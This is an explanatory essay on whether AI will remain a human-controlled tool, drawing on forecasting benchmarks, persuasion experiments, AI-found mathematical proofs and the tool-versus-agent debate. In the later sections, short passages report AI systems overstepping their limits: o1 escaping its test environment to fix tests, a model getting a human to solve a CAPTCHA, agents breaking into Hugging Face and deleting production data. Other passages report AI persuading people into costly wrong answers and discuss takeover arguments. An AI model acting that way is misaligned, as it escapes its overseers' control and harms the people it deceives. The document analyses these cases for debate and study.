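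Another objection in the post is that AI can also use tools, including other AIs, and can hire people. If the lawyer gets credit for what the AI finds, then an AI that paid her to check its doubtful cases could get credit for what she finds. The two teams might have the same members and the same score, but differ in who set the goal and who could stop the work. Calling the result a win for people with tools therefore assumes that people are in charge.

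Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, controlling it becomes a much easier problem. That follows only if the people contribute something of their own. Someone who can do no better than accept an AI's answers may have no independent way to notice when they are wrong, even though she and the AI together score as well as the AI alone.

### Speed, cost and numbers

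Narayanan and Kapoor say speed is an important human limitation but consider it irrelevant in most areas of work. When a task needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts with narrow tools and people keep control of the whole system. The AI Futures Project replies that even if true superintelligence is impossible, people will still face minds that are as capable as the brightest humans, run many times faster and can be copied at will.

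A test of quality misses the AI's advantages in speed and cost, which can lead firms to stop using people even where people still improve the work. In the contract example, suppose the AI takes a minute and costs ten cents per contract, while a lawyer using it takes half an hour and costs $50 more. If she finds six more errors per 100 contracts, each extra error found costs about $833. A firm that loses $10,000 whenever it misses an error will pay for her, but a firm that loses $500 will not. And if a thousand copies of the AI checked 60,000 contracts an hour, it would take 30,000 lawyers to keep up.

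Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this pressure in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They write that if a person has to approve every step, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer forms of control that use less human time, such as audits, continuous monitoring, and systems that pass uncertain decisions to a person. If the AI marks ten of the 100 contracts as doubtful, and those ten contain five of the errors it missed, a lawyer who reads only those ten and finds three of the five costs $167 per error found. Her review adds less than before but is much easier to justify, provided that the AI can reliably identify its uncertain decisions.

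Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that markets will mostly favour human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the added risk to restrain them. This restraint is strongest while AI is unreliable and the firm pays for its own mistakes. As AI improves, a lawyer who checks its work finds fewer of the remaining errors but costs as much as ever. The firm has even less reason to keep her when customers or the public bear the losses. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to reinforce the market here, and they describe many industries that neglected safety until governments made them pay for it.

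Rivalry can also make speed valuable in work that does not seem to need it. A trader gains by acting before other traders, even if society would lose nothing if they all waited a minute. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers to pause trading. The essay cites this as a regulatory success, and it shows that people can deliberately slow a system down when one authority governs all the competitors. No single authority governs rival armies, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.

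### The exchange over biology

Scott Alexander and the rest of the AI Futures Project team agree that some error is irreducible, but they see no reason why the limit should fall at the human level. They also doubt that there is a single human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, and better methods raise the record further. Around 1985, the political scientist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasting formally, and identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. The forecasting site Metaculus later developed better ways to combine many people's predictions. Anyone looking for the ceiling in 1980 would have placed it at the level of professional pundits. The team compares this to concluding that nothing can move faster than 25 miles an hour because that is the fastest runner's speed.

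They also argue that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where achieving the lowest possible Brier score (a measure of forecasting error) brought no advantage, so there is no particular reason to think that people have achieved it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that Alexander assumes human ability is set by biology, a view their essay rejects. They ask whether he thinks they mean that a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. They agree with him that human performance is not fixed, and are puzzled that he treats this as a refutation, since it is central to their view. Research that uses AI may even lead to better training for forecasters, so AI can improve human performance as well as machine performance. They say forecasting, unlike chess, needs relatively little computation, so a fast machine has no decisive advantage.

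If people forecast well because of their training and data, it hardly matters which abilities evolution favored on the savanna, and this answers the argument from evolution. But Tetlock and Metaculus improved forecasting through better methods, without changing the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows for this kind of progress, yet each advance also showed that the previous best had not been close to the limit, so they need a reason to think that today's best is. Forecasting takes little computation, which is a reason to think that speed will not help much, but AI might still be better at judging which facts matter. Alexander's team concedes in a footnote that the limit for forecasting could be exactly at the current human level. They say there is little evidence either way, and expect most cognitive skills to have a maximum above that level.

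*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but argues that it hardly matters. The post compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. No machine will ever be better than people at Candy Land, but that isn't evidence about how machines will do at games of skill. The post expects AI to become slightly superhuman at forecasting and wildly superhuman at most other things. If so, forecasting is a poor test, since Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about it and wrong about the range of tasks it is meant to represent. The post tentatively accepts persuasion, their other example, as a meaningful test.

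### Co-superintelligence

Narayanan uses "co-superintelligence" for people whose abilities AI has raised far beyond what they could do alone. He compares AI to a crane, which does the heavy lifting while its operator stays in control. He calls what AI can do by itself the floor and what people can do with it the ceiling, and says the ceiling rises only if people work to raise it. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and trying new ways of working with AI.

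Narayanan also tries to master a task before using AI for it, because otherwise he would lose what little skill he had and depend on the AI even more. Loss of skill also threatens the complementarity between people and AI. A lawyer who lets AI check every contract for five years may no longer notice the errors it misses, so she could end up contributing nothing even if the AI never improved. Narayanan allows that people may become unable to keep up with AI in some distant future, but thinks it is far too early to stop trying.

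Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) use the word "superintelligence" differently in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. Their term "co-superintelligence" refers to AI helping people reach abilities beyond their current ones. They argue against building AI that improves itself without people. They want developers to train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and to create benchmarks that measure how well it collaborates.

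But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to far surpass people on every measure in the long run. If their programme succeeds, they think it will end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They believe that people and AI working together will get there sooner, and that this will give people more chances to guide the process. They see the partnership as a safer route to superintelligence. Narayanan doubts that anyone can build such a system, and hopes that people with AI will stay ahead of AI alone.

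They still want people to remain necessary to all kinds of decisions. If AI surpassed people on every measure, involving people might no longer improve the results. People would then have to insist on deciding for themselves, even where the AI would have decided better.

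## Tests of AI against humans with tools

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that test their view of human ability. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their self-interest.

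Under this wording, an AI would not refute the predictions by beating untrained volunteers, tying with experts, or changing people's opinions without getting them to do something that harms them. The predictions also have no deadline, so a tie in 2026 is consistent with them but cannot confirm them.

### The smallest possible error

A forecaster's Brier score, the average squared gap between her probabilities and the outcomes, has a minimum that chance sets. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster says *p*, her expected score is

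q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is the irreducible error, and the second is her own mistake. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, the scores work out as follows (lower is better):

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |

No forecaster can expect a Brier score below 0.21 on such events without new information that changes the odds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls the Brier score a proper scoring rule because forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misreporting what they believe.

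The table also shows why forecasting contests often end without a clear winner. The forecaster who says 0.8 is wrong about the odds, yet she beats the one who says 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time. On average, she does worse by only 0.01. It would take about 340 independent questions like this for that gap to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

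Nobody knows the true chance of a real event, but researchers can still split a forecaster's record into three parts, using a method that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits to Murphy in 1973. *Uncertainty* is how mixed the outcomes were, *reliability* is whether events the forecaster called 70 percent likely happened 70 percent of the time, and *resolution* is how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. These parts do not show how much of the error was irreducible, because someone with better information might have separated the events further.

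Estimates of how much better than the best humans forecasting could get are therefore guesses based on other cases. Daniel Reeves, who wrote *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, helped compare prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models for American football, baseball and film revenues, and the markets were only slightly better. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately keep matches even. Markets improved on blind guessing by 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, while professional forecasters improve on it by 0.13 on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions.

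Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 percent. His rough calculations suggest that if skilled humans gave a 50 percent chance to an event that later happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say whether a gain of four points would count as "meaningfully" better.

### The ForecastBench comparison

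The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters. In October 2025 the leading language model's Brier score was about a quarter worse than the superforecasters', according to figures in Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026*. At the time, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasted two guesses about when AI would catch up. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had expected one or two.

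Nine months later, in July 2026, the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

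Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best specialised AI scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026). Someone who always says 50 percent scores 50, and an infallible forecaster scores 100. The superforecasters' and the best AI's scores both correspond to a Brier score of about 0.097, so the gap between them is negligible.

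The comparison is weaker than these decimals suggest because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Warren Hatch, who runs a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, Good Judgment, calls for a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. He has a commercial interest, but he is right about the design.

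Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. The benchmark's human baseline is the median of the superforecasters' individual forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of having many forecasters but none of the benefit of discussion. The objection matters more for Narayanan and Kapoor because their prediction is mainly about teams.

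The benchmark consists of *dataset questions*, which computers generate from series such as stock prices, and *market questions*, which come from forecasting platforms. AI has an obvious advantage on dataset questions because looking up a lot of data helps answer them, so it was notable that Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. But entrants can see the current market price for these questions, and an earlier model's forecasts, those of GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw.

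In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) tested how much the entrants added to those prices. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse on market questions than the price they had been given. None clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A tie between them is less informative than it looks if both owe much of their accuracy to the same traders.

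The *Financial Times* found a similar dependence when it tested an AI system on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The system matched the market, but according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, though this is the company's claim about its own product.

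### AI against the Metaculus Pros

Metaculus runs the contest that best fits the prediction. Ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their record, compete with AI systems, or "bots", on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, of which the Pros answered 99. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. Metaculus formed a bot team by combining the answers of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer.

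The head-to-head score for an event that happens is 100 × ln(b/h), where *b* is the bot team's probability and *h* is the human Pros'. A score of zero is a tie. If the bots' probability is 60 percent and the Pros' is 62 percent, the bots score about −3.3.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
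| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the Pros did, in relative terms. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 percent of the time if the two teams were equally good. Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.08.

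These Pros are trained, can pool their knowledge, and have at least simple tools. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, so the contest may partly compare AI alone with people using AI. The contest's questions also extend well beyond geopolitics, to petrol prices and Tesla deliveries, and they resolve within months.

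Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people and bots, favour AI a little more. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August a bot led the summer cup with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer cup.

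Some start-ups point to their profits instead. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That requires some skill, but a fast system can also search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, which no person has time to do. Profit therefore reflects speed and diligence as well as accuracy.

By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. He is more cautious about conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on these. Decision-makers often care most about conditional questions because they want to know what would follow from each option.

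This evidence is consistent with the forecasting prediction, since AI has caught up with trained humans on short-term questions but has not meaningfully passed them. But matching humans is weak evidence that AI can't do much better, because an AI that was going to become far more accurate would also match them at some point. The bot team's score rose from −20 to −1.25 in about a year, and its small gain since then is too uncertain to show whether it has plateaued or is still improving. Astral Codex Ten suggested in July 2026 that one more year would give a good idea of which it was and that two would settle the question.

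Even if AI only ever matched human forecasters, its speed and lower price would matter in practice. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, let Alexander ask its AI whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system answered 7 percent within five minutes and cost him $8. A human superforecaster told him 5 to 10 percent. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. The prediction doesn't cover price, so AI could take over most forecasting work without proving it wrong.

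### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor explained in advance why many persuasion studies would not test their prediction. In a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, people were only asked whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, and they lost nothing by believing it. Other tests required a small sacrifice, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any manipulation.

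The same forum post argues that the prediction is already failing and cites a controlled experiment from 2025. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4 percent of the debates that had a winner. The result is striking, but it does not test the prediction, because the human debaters were ordinary participants rather than trained persuaders, and the experiment measured changes in people's agreement with a proposition, not their actions.

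The largest experiments of 2025 also measured opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiments didn't include human persuaders, so they don't show whether AI is more persuasive than trained people.

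A smaller experiment came closer to the prediction because mistakes cost its participants money. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned a bonus for success. Across 1,242 participants, people followed the AI's advice about 68 percent of the time and the human's about 60 percent. When the advice was wrong, the figures were about 46 and 35 percent, and people who followed it earned less.

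Those participants did act against their own interests, and AI was better than people at getting them to do so. Of the persuasion studies here, this is the strongest evidence against the prediction. But the human persuaders were still amateurs, and the stakes were small. The participants were also trying to protect their interests but were mistaken about a fact. It may be much harder to talk people into something they know will hurt them, though fraudsters rarely need to, because they can deceive victims about the facts.

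*AI is Not Normal Technology* also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. If the conversations did contribute, the harm was far greater than any in an experiment. But such cases don't show how often chatbots succeed in manipulating people, or how they compare with human manipulators.

Researchers may never be able to run a full test in a laboratory, because no ethics committee would let them talk volunteers into serious harm. Fraud could provide better evidence. If criminals who use AI to hold conversations took more money per person contacted than experienced human fraudsters do, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

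### Is mathematics like chess?

According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in mid-2026 gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical questions, during the year. In November a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that the proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, and that a separate proof of the general version, by people working without AI, appeared the same day. A proof found with AI is therefore not necessarily beyond people working without it.

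Humans appear to have contributed less to other results. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. A formula with *n* yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. Under the hypothesis, every method needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

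On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. The paper describes an operator that does not. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

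Both results bear on a broader claim in the same passage of the essay, that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which AI can far outperform people as it does in chess. They don't test the two predictions, which concern elections and persuasion. Mathematics resembles chess in some ways, since its rules are exact, a machine can check the result, and chance causes no irreducible error. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore count it among the exceptions.

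The comparison is harder to sustain for finding a proof. A specialist could have written out a five-page argument by hand, but people had lacked the idea. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that finding an idea is also a search, which more computation makes faster. But much of drug design, engineering and legal argument is a search for ideas too, and if all of that is like chess, the exceptions are no longer few. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* takes this view, treating chess, mathematics and programming as early cases of what will happen in most fields.

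These fields still differ in how their results are checked. A proof checker can verify a mathematical argument, while a new drug needs a trial. That difference helps explain why AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, and Narayanan and Kapoor could defend their distinction better with it than with speed.

In these two cases, AI clearly went beyond the human baseline, which was the mathematical community with its earlier tools, including decades of published work. People supplied the earlier mathematics and checked or simplified the new results. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. Exceeding that baseline doesn't show whether a mathematician with Claude would have done better than Claude alone. The Riemann proof came from such a partnership, but nobody has reported a comparison run without the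 mathematician.

### What people add to AI

In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial. The trial covered about 106,000 women and compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

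The trial is good evidence that doctors do better with AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show what the radiologists added. AI alone might have found fewer cancers or just as many.

A much smaller American trial did make that comparison. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 would have scored higher on these cases if they had followed its answers more often. However, written cases make the AI look better than it would in practice, because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

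Which facts a person gives a model matters a lot. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Language models that received the full scenario named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, while people who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent. They often left out important details or failed to recognise the right suggestion. The participants were lay people, so the result is not evidence that trained professionals would do as badly, but it shows that people can perform badly with a model that can identify the condition when given the full scenario.

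*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were largest in tasks that involved making a decision, and teams did better in tasks that involved creating something.

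Those experiments predate the models of 2026, and many used people with little practice working with AI. If the pattern holds, though, it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's broader hope. Every task at which AI overtakes people would move from the group where teams gain to the group where they lose, unless people learned when to defer to the AI.

Chess went through this whole sequence. Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue by four games to two in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. Human-computer teams then had an advantage for some years, but the programs kept improving long after they had drawn level with top humans. According to Astral Codex Ten, a one-pawn handicap was once enough for top humans to win again, but the programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns. Forecasting in 2026 may be roughly where chess was in 1997, or it may have a limit on performance that chess lacked.

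People and AI still seem to complement each other in forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on questions from busy prediction markets. The system did worse than the market consensus, but combining the two did better than the consensus alone. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Market consensus is an imperfect measure of human forecasting, since bots now trade in these markets too.

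As with the lawyer and her contracts, the gain from combining the market's forecasts with the AI's depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose the market's average squared distance from the true chance is 0.01 and the AI's is 0.02, and neither is biased upwards or downwards. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average of the two forecasts has an error of 0.0075, which is lower than the market's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of 0.011, which is higher than the market's. An AI that takes its forecasts largely from market prices will share the market's errors, so it will add little even if it scores well.

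## Is AI a tool or a new kind of agent?

Comparing people who use AI with AI that works alone assumes that AI is a tool. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that it will remain one. They and their critics often misunderstand each other, partly because "agent" has at least four meanings in this debate.

### Four meanings of "agent"

| Meaning | Example | Do Narayanan and Kapoor accept it for AI? |
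|---|---|---|
| *Multi-step software*: a program that takes several actions to complete a task | A coding agent that writes a program, tests it and fixes the errors | Yes |
| *Goal pursuer*: a system that keeps working towards the same result as circumstances change | A system with orders to raise sales that tries new methods when old ones stop working | Their thesis can allow it |
| *Party with interests*: something for which events can go well or badly, and which may have a claim to be heard | A person or, in law, a company | No |
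| *New species*: a population of such parties that could outlast or replace people | The machines of science fiction | No |

A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the next. A chess program pursues a win from millions of different positions, but losing does it no harm. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a forum post, treats agency as a matter of degree. Chess programs have a little because they can choose moves in a game, and people have the most because they make long-range plans.

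In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to visions of AI as something like a separate species and reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future." This also rules out AI as a party with interests that has a say in what becomes of it. Narayanan leads a research team that tests AI agents, so he does not object to software that carries out multi-step tasks. The essay's position allows, for example, a system that pursues a sales target for a month while its owner can change the target or switch it off.

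In a footnote to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the question of how an individual user should picture a chatbot, so they don't object to someone treating one as a co-worker. A user might write clearer instructions by imagining a new colleague who knows nothing about the project. But that habit would not help a court decide who pays when the system loses a client's money.

### What makes AI a tool

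Narayanan and Kapoor use "tool" more broadly than people did in earlier debates about AI safety. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a narrow definition in which a tool works out which action would score best and shows the result to a person, while an agent also takes that action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which ranks routes but doesn't drive the car.

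By Karnofsky's definition, a coding agent is not a tool, since it runs the code it writes. But a crane is a tool even though it does the lifting itself, and for Narayanan and Kapoor a coding agent can be one too, if people and organisations control it.

Narayanan develops the crane comparison in *What will be left for us to work on?* He expects running, understanding and controlling the machine to become the whole job in many professions. He also compares this change to one on boats, where rowers steered while they rowed, so steering was not a separate job. Once engines moved the ship, human jobs became more specialised, and a modern ship may have dozens of roles concerned with where it should go and how to get there.

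Narayanan expects AI researchers to spend less time building systems and more time evaluating them. Each more capable general-purpose model creates more evaluation work, because someone has to test it in fields such as law and journalism. He guesses that around half of the papers at a major machine-learning conference should be about evaluation. He opposes automating peer review, because researchers who let AI judge their papers would also let it set the direction of their field. He predicts that as AI solves more scientific problems, some people will specialise in turning its solutions into explanations that humans can understand.

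In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark of Anthropic describes much the same shift at his own company but expects a different outcome (Clark, 2026). He says that some colleagues no longer write code but instead direct Claude and check its work, forming a "verification layer" above a much larger organisation of AI systems. Anthropic's staff now build instruments to observe these systems and work out which behaviour is normal. In one experiment, a single researcher directed nine AI research agents. Clark adds that people often slow the systems down, and that learning how to avoid this is one of the largest tasks.

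People's shift from doing work to supervising AI is not evidence for either side, because it could be a lasting division of labour or a stage that ends when supervisors no longer add enough to justify the delay they cause.

The crane comparison also makes control look easier than it is. An operator can watch the load and stop the crane at any moment, whereas an AI agent may take thousands of steps between checks. A commenter on *What will be left for us to work on?* pointed out that crane operators have protective equipment, regular training, a licence and an employer with insurance, and asked whether AI would need similar safeguards. If so, the comparison supports quite a lot of regulation.

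### A fact and a demand

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that "we can and should remain in control of". This means both that people are able to keep control of AI and that they ought to. If AI were a tool by nature, as a hammer is, there would be no need to say that people ought to control it. Narayanan himself warns against letting AI systems act alone in ways that threaten human control, so he must think they could act that way.

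His position makes most sense if "tool" describes a system's role in an organisation. A system is a tool as long as people set its aims, can turn down its proposals and can stop it. The same model might then be a tool at one company and something else at another. The factual claim is that organisations mostly do use AI in this way, and the evidence for it comes from how they work now. The demand that they continue to do so has to be supported by reasons to think that people will be willing and able to comply.

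Narayanan offers a rule of thumb for the factual claim. For now, he says, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work where mistakes have serious consequences, and run without people. Companies that rushed to automate their processes have met unexpected costs and legal liability, for example when an agent deleted production data. He therefore thinks that AI remains mainly a technology for collaboration. But he hopes that agents will become more reliable and that automation will get easier. If they do, this reason for keeping people involved will weaken, and the demand to do so will need another justification.

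*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to view AI as merely a new tool, particularly one that people can control without technical breakthroughs. The post accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right on policy, but for nearly the opposite reason. In its view, AI is so abnormal that slowing work on defences would be dangerous.

### Why training might produce goals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would have aims incompatible with human survival. A companion page to the book, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, argues that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them, because AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

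One plausible mechanism is that developers reward a system for finishing hard tasks, where the first attempt usually fails. Training then strengthens whatever makes the system look for another way to finish. This persistence helps with almost any task, so the system may also show it in situations nobody trained it for.

The companion page gives two examples. OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Both systems found a method their developers had not intended, which is good evidence that they pursued goals within a task. The examples do not show that either system carried a goal of its own from one task to the next, which is closer to what the fear of a takeover depends on.

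Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a sentient AI determined to destroy humanity could do it, but asks whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. According to the post, Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that AI has wants, only that treating it as if it did is a good way to predict what it will do. Chess players reason this way when they expect a program to protect its queen, without having to suppose that the program is afraid.

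This narrows the dispute a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires AI to pursue goals, not to have interests, so "Computers don't want" can be true without making anyone safer. Sinha may also be right that phrases such as "rogue agency" mislead lawmakers. Reporters used such phrases when OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Better wording might improve the law, but Hugging Face would have needed the same defences whatever words reporters used.

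### Why customers might prefer agents

A separate argument is about what people will choose to build and buy. Proposals like Karnofsky's would have developers limit AI to giving answers, while people approve and carry out every action. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) argued that this arrangement would be unstable because systems that act have two advantages.

One pressure to remove people from decisions is economic. In high-frequency trading, if a person accounts for half the time that a decision takes, then by Amdahl's law faster software can at most double the speed. If the person takes time *h* and the software takes time *m*, removing the person makes the process 1 + *h*/*m* times as fast. When the person needs one second, removing her makes the process twice as fast if the software also needs a second, and 101 times as fast if the software needs a hundredth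 of a second. The faster the software gets, the more the firm gains by removing the person, and at some point it may accept a system that is worse than she is in other respects.

People can also add errors. Branwen writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided chess games between mixed teams of humans and programs.

The other advantage of a system that can act is that it can choose what to learn from. Suppose it has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". It needs on the order of a thousand randomly placed examples to locate the change to within a thousandth. If it can choose its examples, it needs only ten, because it can check the midpoint, discard the half of the line that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Branwen also cites AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which first learned to predict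 the moves in human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level.

Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents can always match tools, since an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. This resembles the argument that a person with an AI can always do at least as well as the AI alone, and it has a similar weakness, because the option to hold back helps only a system that knows when to use it. Branwen accepts that an agent needs enough data to learn this.

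The two advantages support different conclusions, because only the economic one gives companies a reason to grant AI systems more permissions. A system that picks its own training examples takes actions, but a company can allow that and still forbid it to use a bank account or sign contracts. Branwen answers that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings. For instance, so many drivers follow Google Maps that its advice changes the traffic it predicts. That is true, but it shows only that tools have side effects.

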